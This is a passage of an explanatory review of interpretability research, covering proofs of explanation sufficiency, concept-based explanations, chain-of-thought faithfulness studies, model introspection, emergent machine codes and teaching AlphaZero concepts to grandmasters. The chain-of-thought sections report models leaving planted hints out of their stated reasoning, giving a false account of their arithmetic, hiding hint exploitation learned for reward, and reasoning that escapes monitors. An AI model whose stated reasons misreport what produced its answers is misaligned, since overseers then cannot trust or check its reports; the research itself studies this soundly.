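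A hybrid version fixes only some units. It finds a slightly altered input that gets a different label, and does not fix the units that switch on or off between the original input and the altered one.

Kolárik and colleagues tested 100 inputs from each of five datasets: traffic signs, handwritten digits, small photographs, heart-attack risk and obesity. The networks had up to 14 layers for images and 8 for the medical data, usually with 50 units per layer. The older method never finished within the time limit of 5 to 15 minutes on networks deeper than four layers, while the new versions worked on much deeper ones. VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, was slightly faster only on heart-attack risk.

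On the heart-attack networks, fixing units usually produced broader explanations, not the narrower ones one might expect, apparently because the solver had a simpler problem to generalise from. On deeper networks for digits and photographs, however, fixing every unit led to timeouts, which the hybrid version mostly avoided. Networks with 200 units per layer caused more timeouts. Software can use the explanations as proofs, but a passenger could hardly read them as reasons. They can take up megabytes, so people need another program to turn them into pictures.

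### Sufficient sets of concepts

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, build explanations from named concepts instead of pixels. They take a direction for each concept's word from CLIP, a vision-language model, and translate the classifier's activations for a picture into CLIP's space. They erase concepts in that space, translate the result back, and see which label the classifier gives. A set of concepts is an abductive explanation if the label stays the same when they erase every other named concept. It is a contrastive explanation if erasing the set changes the label.

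They applied this to CLIP itself and to two older image networks, ResNet18 and VGG19, using lists of 150 to 300 concepts. The pictures showed either animals and vehicles or satellite views of land. "Harbour" alone was sufficient for some pictures of ships, and "forest" for some pictures of deer. For most of the behaviours they studied, such as correctly recognising cats, ten or fewer explanations covered every picture. Some common explanations were odd, including "boat, sausage, wreck and sea" for ships.

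A single picture can have many abductive explanations. For pictures of lakes that VGG19 mistook for pasture, one search found an average of over 10,000 each. Each explanation may pass the test, but someone has to choose which to show. Canizales and colleagues choose those that recur across pictures.

"Sufficient" also has a weaker meaning here than in the work on pixels. A proof would have to check every combination of the remaining concepts, which is infeasible with 150 concepts. The program checks only the combination in which they are all absent, on the assumption that putting a concept back never changes the label.

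This assumption can fail. Suppose a car stops for a woman on the crossing while a police officer waves traffic through the red light. With both the woman and the officer erased, the car stops for the light, so "red light" passes the test. With only the woman erased, the car obeys the officer and goes, so the red light wasn't sufficient. When Canizales and colleagues put up to ten random concepts back, the label stayed the same in 53% to 99% of cases, depending on the network and the behaviour. So their abductive explanations are well-tested hypotheses in some cases, but in others they hold only about half the time. Canizales and colleagues also prove that minimal contrastive explanations don't depend on the assumption.

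### What the proof is about

A proof of sufficiency applies to the network as the solver represents it. Kolárik and colleagues' solver, for example, uses exact real numbers, while a computer running the network rounds them. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* notes that verifiers also have numerical tolerances. Engineers who retrain the network need a new proof.

The proof also depends on which inputs the solver checks. If it checks every combination of pixel values, explanations get longer because they must hold even for pictures no camera would take. But if it checks only small changes to the image, the guarantee doesn't cover the same crossing in rain.

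Proving that an explanation is sufficient does not verify what its symbols mean, whichever inputs are chosen. If the unit named "red light" also responds to pedestrians, a solver can correctly prove that the unit's activation guarantees a stop, even when the actual light is green. Marra and colleagues regard neurosymbolic systems as interpretable by design when the meanings of the neural and symbolic parts are aligned, and a proof of sufficiency assumes that alignment. In Paul and colleagues' comparison of binary numbers, the network learned to read digits with only the final answers as labels, and this kind of training can produce symbols with the wrong meanings.

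Explaining a symbol in terms of pixels may reveal that it is misnamed. If the pixels that force "red light" lie on a woman in the image and not on the traffic light, an engineer has good reason to distrust the name. The engineer has to notice this herself, because the solver has no definition of a red light to compare the pixels with.

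## When a language model states its reasons, did those reasons produce the answer?

A language model can give reasons in words without a solver or an extraction method. It learned from text that people wrote, including many explanations and justifications. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each in one pass through a network whose input includes every token so far. Language models are therefore a good test of Silver and Mitchell's hypothesis that symbols let a thinking system describe and steer its own activity.

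Reasons that a model writes before its answer are called a chain of thought. They become part of the input the model uses to compute the answer, so they can help produce it. Reasons that it writes after the answer can't have produced it, though they may still correctly describe what did.

Many recent models write a long thinking text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both texts for keywords in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the thinking text mentioned the hint but the visible answer left it out. Both mentioned it in 32.4% of cases and neither did in 11.8%. A user who read only the answer would have seen no mention of the hint about two-thirds of the time. Even when a text mentions the hint, the model may not have given it as a reason.

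Researchers often rely on a model's chain of thought as an account of its computation or as evidence of safety. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought. It classified 217 as relying on the text in one of these ways, including 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous systems. Barez and colleagues argue that a chain is faithful only if its steps affect the answer, the answer depends on them, and no critical cause is missing. They also want the steps to be logically sound, but concede that this isn't a strict requirement. It shouldn't be one, because a model can report bad reasoning accurately.

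### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a model whose stated method differed from the one it used. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the usual school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

The researchers then traced the calculation inside the network. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, explain that the method swaps parts of the network for a more interpretable component, trained to approximate them. The researchers follow the active features through this replacement to the output. For 36 + 59, they found two paths running in parallel:

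1. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
2. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activated a feature for sums that end in 5.
3. The two results combined to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

There is some evidence that the model uses these features. The 6-plus-9 feature was also active when the model completed a citation with the year 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model wrote 1998 instead.

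Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without them.

Barez and colleagues list this among cases in which a chain of thought leaves something out but isn't false. That seems too generous, because the model's explanation included carrying a 1 and the tracing showed no such step. The explanation also wasn't a chain of thought, since it came after the answer. But the tracing may have missed something, because Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts.

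The example shows that a correct answer and a valid method do not establish that the method produced the answer. Knowing which method the model used matters for predicting its mistakes. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that language models look only one digit ahead when they add. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, which gives no sign of a carry, but the carry from 7 + 5 raises that total to 10. A model that looked only at the tens would start its answer with a 3 instead of a 4, an error that a reader who believed it used the school method would not expect.

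Other models have their own ways of adding. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating that helix. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that uses circular representations.

The three steps above explain the sum in ordinary English, so Claude's method isn't a case of the vocabulary gap. Only Claude's own report of the method was wrong. The example also doesn't discredit working that a model writes out before answering. If Claude had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", those tokens would have been part of its input, and carrying might have produced the 95.

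When Claude did write its steps first, tracing showed that some were accurate and others were invented. In a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, Claude computed the square root of 64 internally, which matched its written steps. Another problem required it to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and the prompt suggested that the answer was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, a value it had found by dividing the suggested answer by 5. That value did lead to the final answer, but Claude's written steps left out where it came from.

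### Planting a hint

Tracing a short prompt takes a few hours of human effort, so most tests examine only the text. In the most common test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions and found rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

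In another experiment that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Tests that use only harmful hints may therefore make a model's reasoning look more complete than it usually is.

Training can make models more or less likely to mention the hints they use. Chen and colleagues found that when models learned to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *CRoS* (2026) rewards a model when its answer depends on its written steps. In its examples, the model trained this way mentions the hint but still answers wrongly, while a model trained with an older reward gives the wrong, hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

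*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports unfaithful reasoning without planting artificial hints. When asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes answered yes to both and argued coherently each time. The rate was as high as 13% for some production models, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. Claude's low rate is compatible with the same model mentioning only a quarter of planted hints, because this test detects a bias only if it is strong enough to decide both answers.

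Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete but not necessarily false. No readable text can list everything that influenced a network. They sampled many chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. With the professor's hint and 16 chains, this chance was close to 90% for a small Gemma model but below 50% for two Llama models. Extra chains made little difference when the hint was in metadata or in black squares that marked an option.

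The 90% is not very reassuring, because a user normally reads only one chain. If every chain had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 chains would mention it about 90% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of the text false, but a reader who wants to know what would have changed the answer needs the missing part.

Their better argument is that a hint can influence the answer through the written steps without being mentioned in them. They separated the hint's influence through the text from its influence that bypasses the text, and found that chains that never mentioned the hint still carried part of its effect. In such cases, Claude's 0.8 among them, the steps do help produce the answer, but the reader can't see why the model wrote them.

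### Changing or cutting the reasoning

Other tests alter the reasoning itself. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes these tests as checking whether information passes from the prompt to the reasoning and from the reasoning to the answer, without going directly from the prompt to the answer. Suppose a language model drives the car and writes "the light is red" before "stop". If an engineer changes "red" to "green" in the reasoning and the car still stops, the model may have taken its answer directly from the picture.

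Zaman and Srivastava took chains that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one Llama model with one type of hint. They also tried adjusting a model's weights until it unlearned a single reasoning step, then checking whether its answer changed. In at least half of the chains they could evaluate from that Llama model, unlearning at least one of the steps changed the answer. Gemma's chains did better on the first test than the second, so the result depends partly on which test is used. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that there is no gold standard for settling such disagreements, because nobody has the model's true reasoning to compare with.

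Editing a finished chain can also give misleading results. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models reading a completed chain tend to copy the answer at its end. Corrupting an earlier step may then have no effect, even if the model needed that step while writing. For this reason, the paper also tests models by stopping them partway and asking for the answer immediately. After one step, they gave the correct answer in fewer than 5% of the cases they eventually got right.

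On easier questions, however, a model may settle on its answer early. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) made models answer before they had finished reasoning and also trained classifiers to predict the final answer from the network's activations. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, both methods predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, well before the text revealed it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy started much lower and rose gradually. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) measures how much text models write after their predicted answer stops changing. This text comes before the stated answer but works more like an explanation given afterwards.

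*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between whether a model's answer was correct and whether its reasoning was faithful. However, unfaithfulness in the final answer step increased with the model's uncertainty about the answer, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80.

Some mismatches are visible without an experiment. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment. Anyone who followed the written steps would reach a different answer than the model did.

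### Necessary reasoning with a missing reason

If a model must write out its reasoning to reach an answer, the text can't be a justification for an answer it already had. Emmons and colleagues (2025) tested tasks of this kind and found that monitors reading the reasoning detected their targets almost perfectly. This is some of the strongest evidence that the reasons a model writes can be the ones that produce its answer.

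Necessary reasoning can still omit a reason, however. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave Qwen3-8B patient records with 22 entries, such as age, sex and laboratory values, and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They concentrated on cases where it had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without a chain of thought. They then removed one entry from the record and compared the results over at least a thousand chains. The minimum share of correct answers that the entry influenced is

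R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ is the share of correct answers with the entry and p₀ the share without it. If the model is right 60% of the time when it sees the patient's sex and 48% when it doesn't, then R is 0.12 / 0.60, or 20%.

The actual figures were at least 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry called "query on thyroxine". The reasoning almost never used either entry. A second language model judged whether it did, and when the researchers checked cases where that model had found no use of these entries, they agreed every time.

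They also tested how the entry influenced the answer. They took reasoning that the model had written without the entry, stopped it at the point where the answer had settled, and inserted the entry. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore had to pass through the written reasoning, which the entry shaped without being mentioned in it.

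The method can't show which individual answers an entry influenced, and a model could get a perfect score by labeling every entry important. Bürger and colleagues tested no model larger than 31 billion parameters. They expect an influence to be visible in the text when the model needs many consecutive passes to work it out, but they haven't tested this.

Some models may do less of their reasoning in text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of steps. Tests of written reasoning would reveal less about such a model.

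### Training models to report on themselves

Claude described its addition method incorrectly, partly because its training included human explanations to imitate but no record of its own method. Researchers can reward accurate reports only if they know how the model makes its choices. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) ensured they knew this by training models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. A model choosing between flats, for instance, might have to give quietness twice as much weight as natural light. The researchers then asked the models to state their weights.

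*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that the models accurately stated the weights behind their choices. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from what people usually prefer. This is good evidence that a model's reports can depend on what drives its choices.

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the models may have reported stored knowledge about themselves instead of observing a decision as they made it. Such a report could be right in general but wrong about an unusual case.

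*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) hypothesizes that models can learn to describe their own internal representations and mechanisms, and can do so better than other models trained to explain them.

Singh and colleagues are sceptical of claims that models already inspect their own states. In one experiment they re-examined, models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well, so the task didn't require access to the activations. In another, researchers add the pattern for a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it detects the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from its experiments that models are capable of accurate reports about themselves but don't produce them consistently. Singh and colleagues added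 trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, and four open models often reported these as tampering too. They had apparently detected something unusual, not a change to their activations. (The researchers had no access to the Claude model in the original experiment.)

Singh and colleagues also require a model to have representations about its own representations. That is a reasonable definition of introspection, but a useful explanation only has to depend reliably on what it describes. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, describe a model that correctly infers its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection, but they don't accept a model's description of how it wrote something creative as one.

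### Symbols between the opaque steps

*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, September 2026) proposes having a model produce symbolic checkpoints between its opaque neural steps. People could understand these checkpoints without another tool. Later steps would depend on them, so changing a checkpoint would change what follows.

Yang gives the example of a system that handles refund requests. One checkpoint holds the refund amount, which the company can inspect and correct before paying it. NLProlog, an existing small-scale model, works similarly. It builds a proof from readable symbols, and a neural calculation inside each step measures how similar the symbols are.

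Yang argues that an auditor reading a chain of thought can reject a token but can't trace it to the part of the computation responsible, because the auditor sees each token only after the forward pass that produced it. Making the whole network readable would mean giving every direction in it a separate meaning, which would rule out superposition and greatly reduce how many concepts the network can hold.

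The contrast with chain of thought is weaker than Yang suggests, because Yang treats the production of one token as the whole computation. In a decision that takes hundreds of tokens, the written steps are already readable points between opaque passes, and people can change them. But nothing guarantees that the answer depends on those steps and on nothing else. Yang's definition guarantees only that the answer depends on the readable points. A network could use the refund amount and still send other information around it, like a concept model with a side channel.

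Faithful CoT, which Young describes, is a stricter design that works for some tasks. A language model translates the question into code or logic, and a solver then computes the answer. If the solver receives only the translation, it must derive the answer from that translation. How the model produced the translation remains unexplained, and many questions can't be translated into code.

Suppose Yang's system proposes an £80 refund for an item that cost £50, and its checkpoints are the item, the price paid and the refund due. If only the third is wrong, the error arose in the last step, and an employee can correct it before payment. This makes the checkpoints more useful than an answer alone, but they wouldn't explain why the network turned 50 into 80. They could also mislead, for example if the "price paid" checkpoint held the list price, just as a "red light" unit can respond to pedestrians.

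The paper reports no experiment, and Yang names three unsolved problems. The first is to build a symbol system as broad as a language model's knowledge, which the Cyc project began attempting in the 1980s before pausing in recent years. The second is to find a general way to join neural and symbolic parts. The third is to decide which knowledge follows exact rules and which depends on degrees of similarity. A refund amount is an easy checkpoint because people already agree on what £50 means, but a judgement that a complaint sounds genuine would be much harder to turn into one.

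## What happens when the network uses a concept that people have no word for?

A checkpoint like "price paid" works because people already have the concept, but nobody has a concept for the mixture of texture and contrast that made one of the three cars stop at the red light. Researchers have tried two ways to deal with such a pattern. The engineer could have the network produce its own symbol for the pattern and then try to work out what the symbol means, or she could teach the pattern to people and then name it.

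### Codes that networks invent

Two networks can develop a code by playing a guessing game. The sender receives a picture and outputs one symbol from a fixed list. The receiver gets that symbol and a set of pictures, and must pick the picture the sender received. Training adjusts both networks to make correct picks more likely, without anyone deciding what each symbol should refer to.

Early versions of the game with photographs, from about 2017, used a few carefully chosen categories and image networks that had already learned from human labels. *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, 2021) describes a 2018 test of one of these versions, in which Bouchacourt and Baroni gave networks trained on photographs patches of random noise instead. The receiver could still pick the right patch. A symbol that meant "dog" would not help it do this, so the code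 must have carried low-level details of the image, at least in part.

Dessì and colleagues repeated the test with networks that learned from scratch on 1.3 million photographs. The sender had 2,048 symbols and the receiver chose among 128 pictures, so guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. In some runs both received the same picture, while in others each received its own copy, which a program had cropped, recoloured or blurred. The sender and receiver either had separate image networks or shared one.

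| Pictures in training | Image network | Familiar categories | New categories | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Separate | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Identical | Shared | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Altered | Separate | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |
| Altered | Shared | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% |

The most successful pair used the least readable code. Its symbols had no significant relation to the objects in the pictures, and the pair did almost as well on noise as on photographs. Rewarding only success therefore favoured a code that people could not easily read, much as Kambhampati and colleagues expected of symbols that machines invent for their own efficiency. Altering the pictures made pixel details unreliable, and the symbols then corresponded more closely to the objects.

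Even these better symbols didn't correspond to single English words. One went with birds on branches, another with dogs indoors and another with things that glow in the dark. English can describe each of these with a phrase, so they aren't real gaps in the language. Other symbols covered pictures that resembled each other only loosely, which is closer to a real gap. The phrases only describe what the researchers saw in a sample of pictures, and nobody checked whether a person who knew a phrase could predict when the sender would use the symbol.

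### Five codes for four breeds of cat

In the guessing game, the symbols only identify a picture. In *Concept Bottleneck Model with Emergent Communication Framework for Explainable AI* (2025), Javar and Wakabayashi used invented codes to decide whether a cat was a Ragdoll, Persian, Sphynx or Russian Blue.

1. The sender turns a photograph into a list of at least 24 yes-or-no codes.
2. The receiver, a simple linear classifier, predicts the breed from the codes alone.
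3. The receiver learns from the correct answers. The sender learns from a reward of α × s if the prediction is right and −β × s if it is wrong, where s is the receiver's score for the breed it chose and α and β are fixed weights.
4. After 30 rounds of this training, a program compares every code with 26 attributes that people have marked in the photographs, such as "slender body". It calculates a p-value for each pair and matches the pair with the lowest one, provided it is below 0.1.
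5. From then on, the human annotation replaces the matched code. The whole cycle runs five times.

There were 400 photographs: 320 for training, 40 for choosing the best version of the networks and 40 for testing.

| Cycle | Attribute matched | p-value | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slender body | 0.0045 | 75% |
| 2 | Slim oval paws | 0.0015 | 85% |
| 3 | No visible whiskers | 0.0065 | 75% |
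| 4 | Sturdy round paws | 0.0018 | 80% |
| 5 | Long, tapered tail | 0.0080 | 100% |

Javar and Wakabayashi take this as a sign that the codes became easier to interpret while accuracy improved. I would put much less weight on it.

The perfect score was 40 cats out of 40, so the true accuracy could be as low as 91%. Each photograph is worth 2.5 percentage points, and the experiment ran only once. The number of cats identified correctly fell by four in the third cycle, then rose by eight in the fifth.

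The matches are even weaker. With at least 24 codes and 26 attributes, the program had about 624 pairs to choose from. If the codes were unrelated to the attributes and the tests were independent, the lowest of 624 p-values would average about 0.0016, and about 62 would fall below 0.1. All five reported values are close to 0.0016 or higher. The tests aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. But with 320 photographs, p-values of this size correspond to correlations of about 0.15 to 0.18, whereas a code that stood for slender bodies should have a correlation near 1 with that attribute. The code matched to "no visible whiskers" tended to be active for one breed, whether or not the whiskers were visible.

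Replacing a code with "slender body" doesn't translate it, because the receiver loses whatever the code carried and gets a human judgement instead. By the last cycle, people supplied at least four of the receiver's inputs, even for the test photographs. These annotations may account for some of the rise in accuracy, and a run without the replacements would have shown how much. An explanation that cites the slender body is faithful to the receiver's decision, but it leaves out what the sender had learned.

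Ordinary concept bottleneck models, trained on randomly chosen attributes, averaged 71.5% with five attributes, 96.5% with ten and 99.5% with fifteen. The comparison with five is uneven, because the new system's receiver also had at least 19 unmatched codes. Any new concept would be among these unmatched codes, because the matched ones correspond to concepts that already have names. Javar and Wakabayashi suggest that experts could study the unmatched codes, and accept that some may have no interpretation.

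### New words for a language model

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should coin words for the concepts machines have learned. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, so even concepts they seem to share probably differ in detail. In 2017, for example, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The familiar name encourages readers to assume that the unit matches the human idea of sentiment. A new name would remind them that nobody has established that match.

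A new word should also have a useful level of detail, between a record of every activation and a vague remark about how the system behaves. People could combine it with words they already have, as "house" and "boat" combine into "houseboat".

One objection is that existing words are enough, because people can describe anything at sufficient length. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long description may be possible for any concept, but reply that conversation would be hopeless if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one. That is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it gives up much of the claim in their paper's title, because if a description always exists, some concepts are awkward to express but none are beyond our existing vocabulary.

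Another objection to coining words for a network's concepts is that larger models will come to share human concepts. One reply is that superhuman systems will have abilities people lack, and that people can't reason about adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly in ways that flip a network's decision. But the point about adversarial examples also counts against coining new words, since a word for something people can't reason about wouldn't explain much.

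Adding a word to a language model is fairly simple. The model has a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The researchers add one row, E_w, for the new word w. They write prompts that contain the word, such as "Give me a w answer", and pair each prompt x with a preferred answer y_c that shows the concept and a rejected answer y_r that doesn't. Training then looks for

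min over E_w of the average L(x, y_c, y_r)

where the loss L falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Every other number in the model stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before if nobody uses the word.

Hewitt and colleagues tested new words on Gemma, a language model from Google. When asked for long answers, the ordinary model never met the required length, but it often did when a new word replaced "ensure" in the request. Another new word stood for variety. Without it, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when asked for a number from 1 to 9, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. Using the word raised that chance considerably.

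The words for length and variety conveyed human concepts to the model. Only one word was meant to capture a concept of the model's own, its idea of a good answer. The researchers trained that word on answers that Gemma itself had rated highly. By Gemma's rating, answers to requests for an extremely "good" answer in this sense averaged 3.8 out of 5, and answers to requests for the opposite averaged 3.2. The difference is modest and doesn't show that the new word captures anything the ordinary word "good" would miss.

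### Asking the model what its new word means

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a small Gemma model to explain new words that it had learned only from examples of answers. To test an explanation, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether it changed the answers in the same way as the word did.

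The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples each version closed. A value above 100% means the answers went further than the examples.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
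| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions did well, but Gemma didn't write them alone. A larger model, Gemini, condensed Gemma's answers to twelve questions into a single instruction. Gemini may have inferred some concepts from how Gemma answered rather than from what it said, a possibility the researchers raise for "like". Similarly, Gemini could infer "short text" from very short replies, even if none of them mentioned length.

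Some of the synonyms were strange, such as "lack", which Gemma gave for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They can mislead anyone who relies on a model's own words, because the model may use a familiar word in a sense that people don't know. A reader who saw "lack" in an explanation would have no reason to think of brevity.

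These experiments mostly used concepts that the researchers had chosen and could already name. The closest to an exception was a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. People can define this property but can't recognise it by reading, though the new word let them request it. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the word and 28% of the time when the prompt contained five examples instead.

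Later work has also focused mainly on control. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that new words steered a model better than a common method of light retraining when both used the same data and settings. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains an embedding for a new word on definitions of a concept. Asserting the word strengthens the corresponding behaviour, and negating it weakens the behaviour. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, use a new word to keep users from eliciting bad behaviour. They tie the behaviour to the word during training and then delete the word.

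### Chess ideas without names

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human chess concepts correspond to patterns in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns that don't correspond to human concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

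AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with inferior ones it had considered, and looked for a direction v in the network's activations that could account for the preference:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the preferred and the inferior continuation. Keeping ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, small leaves most of them at zero. An all-zero v meets the conditions as written, so a working version has to exclude it. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

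This produces a great many directions, most of them useless. The researchers narrowed them down in three ways.

- **Late learning.** They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. This favours ideas the program acquired late in training.
- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
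- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild v from the main directions in activations for human games, then from those for AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error, which removed another 27.1% of what was left.

The novelty test measures novelty indirectly. It compares positions from two collections of games, using the AlphaZero network's representations of them, so an idea that grandmasters know but seldom play could pass.

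Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind, took part. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never received a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

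| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 25% | 47% |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose the natural move, developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later and still stand better. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but giving up the queen for a long-term advantage goes against what players learn. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

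Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Gains come in whole puzzles, so an average of 0.85 from eight rises, three ties and two falls must have a standard error of at least about 0.32. The improvement is probably still more than luck, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published standard error implies.

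It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They may have realised that the answers would be counterintuitive and started looking for odd moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think players of this strength are less prone to it. A group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have settled this, but the researchers ran that kind of comparison only for the computer student. The scores may also understate what the players learned. According to the 2023 version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

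If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they gained conreps without symreps, in Silver and Mitchell's terms. They could find some of the moves but had no shared word for the reason behind them. The researchers tried describing one concept as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but they admit that this fits only roughly.

### When known concepts contradict each other

People have to find where a concept is missing before they can teach it. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) search for these gaps by looking for places where a network's representation makes familiar concepts conflict.

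One example is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North Pole and the South Pole. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But on a round Earth, someone who goes down towards the centre gets closer to both. The traveller has no concept of depth, so the two distances appear to contradict each other.

To measure this in a network, the researchers start with three things: a direction q for each named concept, taken from a concept bottleneck model; a set of unnamed directions d, from a sparse autoencoder; and an ordinary classifier trained on the same task. The classifier shows which directions matter for the answer. For inputs near its decision boundary, they average

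F = average of p(1 − p) g gᵀ

where p is the probability the classifier gives to the label and g lists the slopes of its score. The similarity of two directions a and b is then

s(a, b) = aᵀFb / √(aᵀFa × bᵀFb)

which runs from −1 to 1. Two named concepts q₁ and q₂ are frustrated by an unnamed direction d if s(q₁, q₂) has a different sign from s(q₁, d) × s(q₂, d). The size of that product is the amount of frustration, and the pair's score is the largest amount that any d produces.

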